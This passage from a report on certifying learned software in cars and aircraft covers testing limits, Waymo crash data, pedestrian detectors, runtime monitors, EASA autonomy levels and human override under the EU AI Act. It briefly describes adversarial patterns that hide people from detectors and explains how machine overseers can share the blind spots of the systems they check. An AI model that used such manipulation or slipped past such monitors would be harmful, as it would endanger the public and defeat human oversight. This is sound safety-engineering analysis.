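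*x* + *y* − *xy*

An expert who is 99 per cent sure of 10⁻⁹ has *x* = 0.01, which gives a worst-case chance of failure of about one in 100. To support 10⁻⁹, the expert's doubt would itself have to be no more than about 10⁻⁹, and few people are that certain of anything complicated. The worst case is extreme, since a system that failed every time would fail its first test. Adding test results lowers the figure, but no test of feasible length lowers it to 10⁻⁹.

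A belief that software has no faults is more useful when the software is simple. Rushby describes a result showing that when a simple monitor checks a complex system, the rate at which both fail is at most the complex system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor has any fault. If 3 × 10⁵ hours of testing show that the complex system fails at most once in 100,000 hours, and engineers put the probability of a fault in the monitor at one in 1,000, the combined rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would require reducing the probability of a fault in the monitor to one in 10,000.

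This avoids the assumption that two programs fail independently, which Butler and Finelli showed cannot be tested at such low failure rates. But it works only if the safety requirements are correct and the monitor is simple enough to justify such strong confidence. Rushby calls the theory plausible and says it needs practical investigation. He also warns that the examination that supports *p* needs written requirements and a visible design, which software trained on examples lacks.

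### How far a driverless car has to drive

For cars, the usual benchmark is the human driver, which is much easier to meet than 10⁻⁹. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, starts from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to do this.

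Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just bounding it, would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale, and that people would need other methods, along with rules that could adapt while uncertainty remained.

Their test fleet is out of date, because robotaxi companies now drive thousands of cars, but the arithmetic still applies. At 25 mph, human drivers cause about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Koopman and Wagner allow their hypothetical fleet one catastrophic computer failure in 1,000 days. Human drivers would cause about 270 deaths in the same fleet over that time. A self-driving car can therefore be much safer than a human driver and still fall far short of the standard for aircraft.

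### What Waymo's record can settle

Waymo has published the most detailed safety comparison of any driverless fleet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through the end of January 2025. The crash data came from reports that US regulators require, and the mileage came from Waymo. The paper compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places. It includes every crash that met its criteria, regardless of who was to blame.

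Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, fewer in which an airbag fired, and fewer with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where crashes with injuries were 96 per cent rarer (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo's cars.

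For serious injuries, the estimated reduction was 85 per cent, with an interval from 39 to 99 per cent. Small numbers of crashes produce intervals this wide. If a fleet has two crashes where human drivers would have had 13, the reduction is also 85 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 98 per cent. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 96 million miles up to June 2025, the estimated reduction was 91 per cent for serious injuries or worse and 80 per cent for any injury.

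Deaths are too rare for a comparison over these distances. Average human drivers would cause about 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles, and about a third of the time they would cause none by luck alone. A fleet that caused no deaths over that distance could still have a death rate nearly three times the human one. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in its first 275 million miles. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

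Such small numbers are even harder to interpret when a crash was not the autonomous car's fault. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another car. Counting this crash, as the study's method would, substantially raises Waymo's death rate. If researchers exclude it, they should also exclude crashes in which human drivers were blameless, but the records often do not identify those crashes.

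The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo supplied the mileage and its employees did the analysis, though anyone can check the crash reports. Police never hear about many minor crashes involving human drivers, so the human injury rate depends partly on an estimate of how many go unreported. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober driver in a new car. Results from city streets are also weak evidence about safety on motorways, where speeds are higher. These weaknesses probably don't account for an 80 per cent reduction in injuries, but together they make the exact percentage uncertain.

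A good average can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers during the same months that some of the cars were driving past stopped school buses. A flaw that appeared at the rate Cruise estimated for collisions like its San Francisco crash would have only a 5 to 39 per cent chance of showing up in a fleet's first 5 million miles.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence also supports a reduction in serious injuries, though the size of that reduction is uncertain. There is not yet enough evidence to establish the death rate, and far too little to establish a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

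### Deployment as the test

If no test before approval can provide enough hours, deployment is arguably the only real test. Koopman and Wagner's million cars would complete the 3 × 10⁹ hours in just over eight years. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁹, the fleet would have its first catastrophic failure after about ten days, and a regulator could stop it then. Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that software may not need an extremely low failure rate from the start, because developers correct it after a failure, which limits the number of accidents one fault can cause.

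This argument is strongest when each failure does limited harm and the developers can find its cause. It is weak for a nuclear plant, where the first failure may be catastrophic. For cars, supporters can add that human drivers kill people every day, so a long delay also leads to deaths. But that holds only if the new cars are safer, and the data have not yet shown that they reduce deaths.

Whoever deploys such a system also decides who bears the risk of testing it. The National Academies mention that the Wright brothers accepted more danger in flying than anyone accepts today. The brothers were risking their own lives, whereas the pedestrians around a robotaxi have not agreed to the risk. The National Academies also criticise the release of learned systems to the public without assurance of the properties that keep people safe. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems may start with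 less stringent requirements, provided that people openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk and do not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

Software updates make the evidence harder to gather because, strictly speaking, failure-free hours count only for the version that drove them. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars drives 12 hours a day and gets new software every month. Each version then drives about 1.1 million hours. If it has no failures in that time, we can conclude by the rule of three only that it fails less than about 2.8 times per million hours, which is about ten times the human death rate. If every update reset the count to zero, we could never show from such a fleet's driving that it caused no more deaths per hour than human drivers, however many years it drove.

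After an update, a manufacturer should be able to carry over old hours only for functions that it can show the update doesn't affect, which is easier when the software consists of separate parts with clear boundaries. Resetting the count is too strict for most updates, since correcting a map label, for example, leaves nearly all the software unchanged. It is too generous to count all the old hours, because Ariane 5 failed due to a program that had worked on Ariane 4, and Knight Capital lost control of its trading through a faulty installation.

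Rushby's staged approach works for updates as well as for new aircraft. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours. If all 3,000 cars get the update at once, the fleet will have about 36 such failures in ten days. If 30 cars get it for the first ten days and 300 for the next ten, the manufacturer can expect about four failures before the rest of the fleet gets the update. If supervisors ride in those early cars, most of the four failures might do no harm. But if the fault causes a failure only once in 10 million hours, the 330 cars will almost certainly finish their trial without one, and the update will go to the whole fleet.

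## Why learned components are the hardest to certify

If no feasible test can show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, most confidence in a system must come from how engineers specified, built and analysed it. With conventional software, an assessor can read the requirements, trace each one into the code and judge how likely it is that a dangerous fault remains. Learned components get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules engineers write, which weakens all three kinds of evidence. A human supervisor who could reliably override the system could compensate for part of that weakness. When no human can override it, another machine has to compensate instead, and for some learned functions nobody knows how to build such a machine.

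Learned components are the hardest to certify because developers struggle to show in advance that they are safe, even if they turn out to be safe in use. Waymo's cars rely heavily on learned software and have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers. But that evidence comes from tens of millions of miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and certification is supposed to come before that driving.

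A pedestrian detector takes an image from a car's camera and returns a list of boxes, each with a position and a confidence that the box contains a person. It uses a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights, using perhaps a million images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. The program adjusts the weights until the network's boxes match the hand-drawn ones as closely as possible.

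### Examples instead of requirements

A requirement for the detector might be to find every pedestrian within 60 metres in daylight. Engineers can test for this, but they can't break it down into rules because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The National Academies conclude that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. If no image shows a wheelchair user holding an umbrella, nobody has specified what the detector should do about one. If someone forgot to draw a box around a pedestrian in a training image, the specification contains an error that nobody would find by reading the requirements.

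A specification made up of training examples is always incomplete. Suppose that pedestrians vary in only ten ways, such as height, posture, clothing and lighting, and that each can take five values. That makes 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. A million images would leave almost nine-tenths of them without an example, even if every image showed a different combination. Engineers have to assume that a case between two training examples will get a response between theirs, which the National Academies say is hard to ensure for some algorithms. The National Academies want developers to specify how much data a component needs and how the data must vary, and say that engineers need new tools to do this.

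Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, calls for developers to trace each requirement to the code that meets it. In the speed sensor whose reading rolls over at 160 km/h, an inspector could find the line that makes the counter too small. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network this way. A weight of 0.0137 in the detector plays a small part in processing every image, and no requirement specifies its value.

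The detector's known errors also undermine conservative Bayesian inference, the statistical method that comes closest to supporting claims of very low failure rates. The method relies on a strong belief that the software contains no dangerous fault, and nobody can believe that of a detector that will sometimes miss a person. Without that belief, the calculated chance of a failure-free lifetime shrinks towards zero as the fleet keeps driving. The rest of the car therefore has to tolerate the detector's errors.

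### What the tests leave out

Testers of conventional software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If a program has a separate branch for speeds above 160 km/h and no test has gone that fast, the measurement shows that the branch is untested. A neural network has hardly any branches, and every image, even a photograph of an empty car park, goes through the same multiplications. A single test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

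Testers instead measure accuracy on labelled images not used in training, and the result holds only for similar images. Suppose the detector misses 0.1 per cent of people on foot and 5 per cent of wheelchair users. If one pedestrian in 500 in the test images uses a wheelchair, the overall miss rate is 0.11 per cent. Outside a hospital where one pedestrian in ten uses a wheelchair, the same detector misses 0.59 per cent of pedestrians, over five times the test rate.

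Engineers call this mismatch between training data and real use "distribution shift". The National Academies say it often affects medical imaging systems when a hospital with different patients starts using them. It can also occur because the training data left out some conditions, such as snow, or came from a simulator.

Training tends to neglect rare cases. It usually minimises the average error, and improving a case that makes up one example in 500 lowers that average only slightly. The National Academies conclude that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use. The components' statistical methods give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that the components will work equally well in all the conditions they are meant for. The Academies propose dividing the conditions of use into scenarios, then setting an accuracy target and collecting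 data for each one.

Scenarios help with the cases that somebody has thought of. By the rule of three, detecting 3,000 different wheelchair users without a miss would show that the detector misses at most about one in 1,000. Testers can find that many by looking for wheelchair users deliberately, instead of photographing 1.5 million passers-by at random, but they can't look for a kind of pedestrian they haven't thought of.

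A detector can also be right for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A pedestrian detector might learn to rely on the stripes of a crossing, and it would still score well on test images from the same streets. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing the background and checking whether the detector's answer changes.

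Designers want the detector to raise an alarm when an object is unlike those in its training data. But networks tend to learn only the features their task requires, so they may represent a new kind of object just as they represent a familiar one. The alarm is also hard to test, because once engineers have collected images of novel objects, they usually want to train on them, after which the objects are no longer novel. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether the data vary in all the ways that will matter.

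### Deliberate manipulation

People can also deliberately search for a learned component's mistakes. Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers and other changes to real objects. The National Academies cite RobustBench, a benchmark that measures how often image classifiers remain correct after an attacker makes small changes to the image. The best classifiers score not much above 70 per cent.

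That figure shows why an average failure rate can mislead, though it is not the failure rate of a car on an ordinary street, where hardly anyone is attacking it. If one pattern in a billion hides the person wearing it from the detector, random testing will almost certainly miss the pattern, and the calculated risk will be tiny. Once someone finds the pattern and prints it on a jacket, the detector can fail every time. The risk then depends on how hard the pattern is to find and how many people want to use it, and hours of safe driving provide little evidence about either.

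### Retraining

Retraining a detector may change every weight, so developers can't identify a part that the update leaves unchanged. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 15. The new version is better on average, but eight of the 15 may be people the old one detected. Even if the developers repeat all the old tests, they can't simply count the old version's driving hours as evidence that the new one is safe.

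Leaving the detector unchanged would preserve the evidence for its safety, but the streets where it operates would still change. The National Academies call roads and similar settings "open worlds", where a system keeps meeting new kinds of objects even within its intended conditions. They say that developers of such systems need to continually detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. The detector therefore needs updates, even though they weaken the case for its safety.

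Even installing the model can alter it. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one in the vehicle, and that the converted network may not calculate exactly the same results as the original. The developers then have to show that the installed model still behaves like the one they tested.

### Why extra detectors may miss the same people

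Adding a second detector helps much less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. Suppose that 99 per cent of pedestrians are easy to detect and each detector misses one in 10,000 of them, while 1 per cent are hard and each detector misses one in ten. Each detector then misses about 0.11 per cent of all pedestrians. If the misses were independent across all pedestrians, both detectors would miss the same pedestrian about 1.2 times in a million. But even if the misses are independent only within each group, both detectors miss one hard pedestrian in 100, which is about 100 in a million pedestrians overall, over 80 times the first estimate.

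Detectors trained on similar images probably have trouble detecting the same people, and missing or wrong labels that appear in both training sets can cause shared mistakes more directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes among more than 350 language models, which are networks trained on text. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them with different designs. The study did not test pedestrian detection, so it doesn't give a number for cars, but it is a reason not to assume that detectors fail independently.

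Repeated images, like duplicate detectors, can all fail for the same reason. A camera might take 20 images a second, which gives the detector many chances to find a person. Ten misses in a row would practically never happen if each image had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a miss, but the misses are not independent, because a dark coat against a dark hedge looks much the same half a second later. A different kind of sensor is usually more useful than another detector or image. Lidar, for example, does not depend on the colour of the coat.

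### Monitoring a controller and monitoring a detector

For complex software, Koopman and Wagner propose putting the safety requirements on a simple runtime monitor. This works well for learned control. Suppose a network sets the brakes based on the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. A monitor can put the same two numbers into the braking rule and brake if the network waits too long, regardless of how the network made its decision or whether anyone can trace it to a requirement. The National Academies warn that controllers trained by trial and error can behave unstably and crash, but instability also shows up in quantities that a monitor can measure.

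When the pedestrian detector reports that nobody is in the road, a monitor can check that output only by detecting pedestrians itself, and no simple formula can do that from an image. The braking rule doesn't help, because it needs the distance to the pedestrian, and the detector provides no distance for a pedestrian it missed.

Engineers can check part of the claim with a lidar monitor, which can brake for anything tall enough in the lane without identifying it. This covers some of the worst errors. But such a monitor may be unable to distinguish a person waiting at the kerb from a post. Treating every post as a person about to step out would make the car crawl along the street, while ignoring them all would mean missing a child standing between two of them. The Cruise car in San Francisco needed to identify what it had hit as a person, which it could not have done from distance measurements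 alone.

A monitor could also reject outputs that contradict each other, for instance when the detector reports a pedestrian in one image but not in the next. This catches a detector that misses a person in some images, but not one that misses the same person in every image.

Another option is to make the car respond to the detector's uncertainty. The National Academies give the example of an unidentified object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, and give the object plenty of room if it seems able to move. This makes safety depend less on perception and more on control, which engineers can check. But the detector's confidence has to be accurate, so that answers it rates at 99 per cent are right 99 times in 100. The method also fails when the detector assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

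### Learning assurance and the operational design domain

Aviation authorities have tried to replace the missing evidence with evidence about the data and the training. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls this "learning assurance", which its 2024 guidance defines as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, handle data not used in training, and be robust.

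For a pedestrian detector, this would mean checking the labels, keeping training and test images separate, and recording every step from the raw photographs to the installed network. EASA also wants developers to state a quantified limit on how much worse the component may perform on new data. If testers measure an error rate of *e* on *n* independent images, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate on images of the same kind is at most

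*e* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With a million images, the second term is about 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points. When errors are very rare, other formulas give tighter limits. By the rule of three, a million images without an error show that the error rate is at most about three per million. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces a million in 14 hours, so even this test would not rule out a wrong answer about every five hours. One wrong answer seldom causes a crash, but this rate is still far above 10⁻⁹ per hour.

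The meaning of "of the same kind" depends on the operational design domain, which describes the conditions the component is meant to handle. For the detector, it might specify daylight, no more than light rain, and people 0.8 to 2.1 metres tall within 60 metres. Test results apply only within those limits. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, EASA makes these definitions central but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes tables for defining the domain.

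Limits for rain or distance are easy to set in a table, but clothing and posture are much harder to put into numbers. The car must also recognise when it has left its domain. The National Academies warn that if it uses a learned component for this, such as a fog detector, that component's errors can also threaten safety.

EASA does not yet trust learning assurance enough to accept learned components in the most safety-critical software. Aviation engineers assign software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. EASA's 2024 guidance initially accepts no learned components at A or B, and accepts those trained on unlabelled data only at D. A pedestrian detector whose failure could kill people would probably fall outside these limits if it were aircraft equipment.

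Keeping learned components at level C protects people only if engineers correctly classify how severe a failure would be. Engineers had classified the failure that later caused the 737 MAX crashes as "major."

### The draft standard for aircraft

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, are preparing a joint standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee started in 2019 and first examined why existing standards were not enough for AI. The results were published in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* in 2021. The committee opened the draft for comments in August 2025. At that time, the target for publication was still June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of December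 31, 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D and that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A and B. They also describe a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the model that flies too little. It wants applicants to measure properties of that model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

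Good development records do not prove that a detector finds pedestrians, and a company could follow every step and still leave out wheelchair users. But if assessors looked only at the finished model, they would have to rely on testing, which cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate. Records and tests are both useful for an advisory function at level D, but even together they cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

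### Safety cases for cars

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that supplements the standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the handling of data from collection to use, and monitoring after vehicles are sold. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that standards committees can publish sooner than a full standard.

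UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. The National Academies describe this as a structured argument in which evidence and reasoning support each safety claim. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car does not hit pedestrians within its operational design domain. It would support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence, that the detector finds people in time, that the car brakes when the detector finds someone, and that the car stops driving outside its domain.

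A safety case makes gaps easier to find. An assessor can ask why the manufacturer believes that its test images resemble the streets where the car will drive, and will notice if there is no answer. But a safety case does not supply the missing evidence. If nobody knows how often the detector misses people in unusual clothing, the manufacturer can only say so and argue that something else prevents the harm.

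### Proving properties of neural networks

Mathematical proof could in principle cover every input in a range, which testing cannot. The best-known early example involves ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had a table of about two gigabytes that listed the best advice for each situation. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

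*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tests a proof method on these networks. Each network has 300 units that either pass a number on or, if it is negative, replace it with zero. For any fixed pattern of which units do which, the network is a simple linear formula that a computer can check exactly, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, such patterns. The method avoids checking each one by splitting the problem into cases only when it has to. It proved, for example, that a network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within stated limits. It also found an input for which one network broke a required rule.

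Researchers have since applied verification tools to much larger networks. In 2022, the annual competition for such tools added an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the tasks were to show that small changes to particular images, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them, would not change the classifier's answer. This does not prove that the answer is correct or that the classifier will classify a new photograph correctly. In 2025, the National Academies still judged that proofs of this kind cover very restricted changes and do not scale to large, deep networks.

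The main problem with the pedestrian detector is that a proof would need a mathematical statement of when an image contains a person, and nobody has one. Even much faster tools would not solve this. Engineers could write down what ACAS Xu should do because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Proofs, like monitors, therefore work better for learned control than for learned perception.

### Frozen models, open roads and narrow functions

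Critics can reply that the argument confuses two kinds of software. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rules do not allow continuous learning in certified environments. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. A fixed detector generally gives the same answer for the same image, and assessors test the same version that is used in the vehicle.

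Freezing the detector is important because nobody could sensibly certify one that kept changing. But freezing it fixes none of the problems from its original training. Its training data may still lack wheelchair users, and it may still rely on the stripes of a crossing to detect people or miss the same people as its backup.

Much of the difficulty comes from the open road rather than from learning. A hand-written detector would also miss pedestrians in fog or behind a parked van, and its programmers would have just as much trouble defining a pedestrian. Engineers tend to use learning where nobody can write the rules, so learned components usually have the hardest tasks. A driverless train behind barriers may not need a pedestrian detector, and restricting the train's environment can do more for its certification than any improvement in training.

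Still, learning adds difficulties of its own. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Although the task was narrow and engineers already knew how to program it, Collins and the FAA had to agree on new kinds of evidence for the network. These difficulties were manageable, presumably in part because the older algorithm could supply correct answers for comparison, but no such algorithm exists for detecting pedestrians.

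The Collins function also supports the more hopeful view that narrow learned functions are getting close to approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA has accepted a method for showing that the network complies with FAA rules. In Europe, the likely early candidates are systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft, according to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*.

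These projects show that learning does not rule out certification. But the Collins network is at level D, and a pilot can ignore its advice, so a bad recommendation may waste some fuel. A runway warning also leaves the decision to the pilot. So authorities are starting with systems that a person can still correct. These approvals will give engineers practice with the new methods, but will provide little evidence about a detector that has to find a pedestrian with nobody watching.

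### General-purpose models

Large language models and other general-purpose systems are harder to certify than the pedestrian detector. A company that builds its own detector can at least choose the images, check the labels and state the conditions of use. With a general-purpose model, the buyer usually cannot examine all the training data, and the range of possible inputs has no clear boundary. That makes both learning assurance and an operational design domain hard to apply.

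In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would consider large language models but did not yet cover them. EASA (2026) released a further draft for comment in June. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the draft would allow off-the-shelf models only under strict limits on how critical their function is, and treats artificial general intelligence as impossible to certify at present. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* listed large language models among the research topics at the agency's annual AI conference.

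## What regulators require before override may be removed

The machine-learning functions closest to approval in aviation leave the decision to a pilot, so approving them would not settle whether a system can operate without one. Regulators in aviation and other fields are now writing rules on that question. They disagree on whether a system must have a person who can stop it or only has to be safe enough, and on whether a second machine may take that person's place.

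### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share authority with the people who use them. At Level 1, the AI informs or advises and a person decides. At Level 2, the AI can also choose and carry out actions, but the person can intervene in each one. At Level 3, which EASA calls "advanced automation", the AI has full authority. Level 3 is divided into 3A, where a person keeps some power to intervene, and 3B, where nobody can intervene.

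EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) distinguished Level 3A systems, whose decisions and actions humans could override, from Level 3B systems, whose actions they could not. Its example of a 3B system was one that maintains safety after people have lost oversight, which can happen when a drone's radio link fails.

In its March 2024 guidance, EASA renamed 3A "safeguarded" and 3B "non-supervised". After an alert, a person overseeing a 3A system can override selected decisions when safety or security requires it. For example, a drone fleet supervisor might end one drone's flight after a warning. A 3B system operates without an end user, so nobody can override it. EASA postponed defining the exact boundary between the two and provisionally based it only on whether an end user is present.

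The two definitions can put the same system in different classes. Suppose a drone's operator sits at a console, but the drone's avoidance manoeuvres start and finish within half a second. The 2023 definition points to 3B because nobody can override such a manoeuvre, while the 2024 definition points to 3A because the operator is present. Presence is easier for an assessor to check, but relying on it may give the drone credit for an override that nobody could use in time. EASA reduces this risk by telling applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

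The 3A override also depends on the alert, so a human may be able to override a 3A system only for faults that the system detects.

The 2024 levels apply only to systems that contain machine learning. The software that made Qantas flight 72 dive was conventional, so the levels would not have applied to it, although nobody on board could have stopped the first dive in time to prevent the injuries.

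### Remote and delegated oversight

On June 3, 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, the first version to explore Level 3, and took comments until August 12. In its announcement, EASA describes operations in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present". A paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities describes Level 3 as automated operation with limited or no real-time human intervention. EASA's public descriptions have therefore shifted from what a person can override to where the person is and how much they intervene.

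The unsigned blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the draft in more detail. According to the post, a human safeguards a 3A system from a distance and can step in when alerted, while no human is involved at 3B. The post also reports two new terms that do not appear in EASA's announcement or conference paper. In "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In "delegated oversight", an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human.

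Remote oversight works only if somebody is free to answer. A storm that sets off every drone's alert at once could cause a backlog like the one Waymo's remote staff had during the San Francisco power failure.

Delegated oversight avoids such a backlog because every drone can carry its own overseer. The overseer resembles a runtime monitor and has the same limits. A simple program can watch for a low battery or a drone leaving its permitted area, but an overseer that has to recognise people on the ground may miss the same people as the system it oversees. The overseer's independence is therefore the most important part of the blog's description and the hardest for an applicant to prove.

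The blog also describes a proposal called "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, without credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an AI that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, if an EASA board agrees. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take the level below a set minimum.

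An applicant whose system lands an aircraft after its only pilot collapses would have to show how rarely the system takes over wrongly as well as how often it saves the aircraft. Suppose a pilot collapses once in a million flights, and the system then lands safely 95 times in 100. It prevents 0.95 crashes per million flights. But if it also takes over from a healthy pilot by mistake once in 50,000 flights, and 5 per cent of those landings end in a crash, it causes one crash per million flights and makes flying slightly more dangerous.

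### No aviation rule for Level 3 yet

A concept paper is non-binding guidance on what EASA may later require. The formal proposal so far is NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment" from November 10, 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas.

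Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

Level 3 thus has draft guidance but no proposed rules of its own. In 2023, EASA expected Levels 3A and 3B to arrive between 2035 and 2050, and full autonomy probably after that. It noted that the drone industry was pushing for earlier dates.

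EASA also warns in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. For the 737 MAX, an honest answer would have included the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries, has the most explicit duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button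 or a similar procedure.

Two phrases soften these duties. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the people in charge need the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is necessary because some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe state in which to halt.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts.

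The Act affects aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the authorities must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed aviation rules, and similar articles cover cars. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the high-risk requirements. "Take into account" leaves more room than "comply with", so an aviation rule could adapt the stop function to an aircraft that has to keep flying.

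### Whether a machine can be the overseer

According to the blog, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. This is easy to accept for remote oversight, where a person supervises from a distance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties under the Act, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that the human be present. On this reading, the person can be miles away, but delegated oversight may fall short because it may leave nobody able to override the system.

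On a strict reading, a machine cannot be the overseer because the Act says "natural persons". The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority, and nobody can train or authorise a machine in that sense. Proportionality determines how much those people must be able to do, but does not allow a machine to replace them. EASA seems to have had a similar concern in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Its roadmap suggested that Article 14 might need updating before autonomous products could go into service.

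A more flexible reading starts from the purpose of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risk. Suppose a learned component triggers a lift's emergency brake within 50 milliseconds. No person could override that decision in time, so requiring an override would ban a useful safety device. Proportionality must therefore sometimes permit individual acts that no one can override. If an independent machine can prevent the harm and a person can't, supporters of this reading can argue that the machine is the proportionate measure.

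They can also point to the Act's introductory text. As *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) summarises it, oversight measures may include built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. An independent overseer that forces a drone to land is arguably such a constraint.

The strict reading fits the words better. The same passage mentions responsiveness to a human operator and oversight by competent persons, which suggests that built-in constraints are meant to support people. The lift is not a counterexample, because a technician can still take it out of service. Knight Capital's staff likewise could have disconnected their whole trading program, although they could not stop individual trades. A machine overseer with no person behind it would probably not satisfy Article 14 where the article applies directly. The flexible reading is more likely to be accepted in aviation, where the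 authorities only have to take the article into account. No court has had to decide between the two readings, because the duties do not yet apply.

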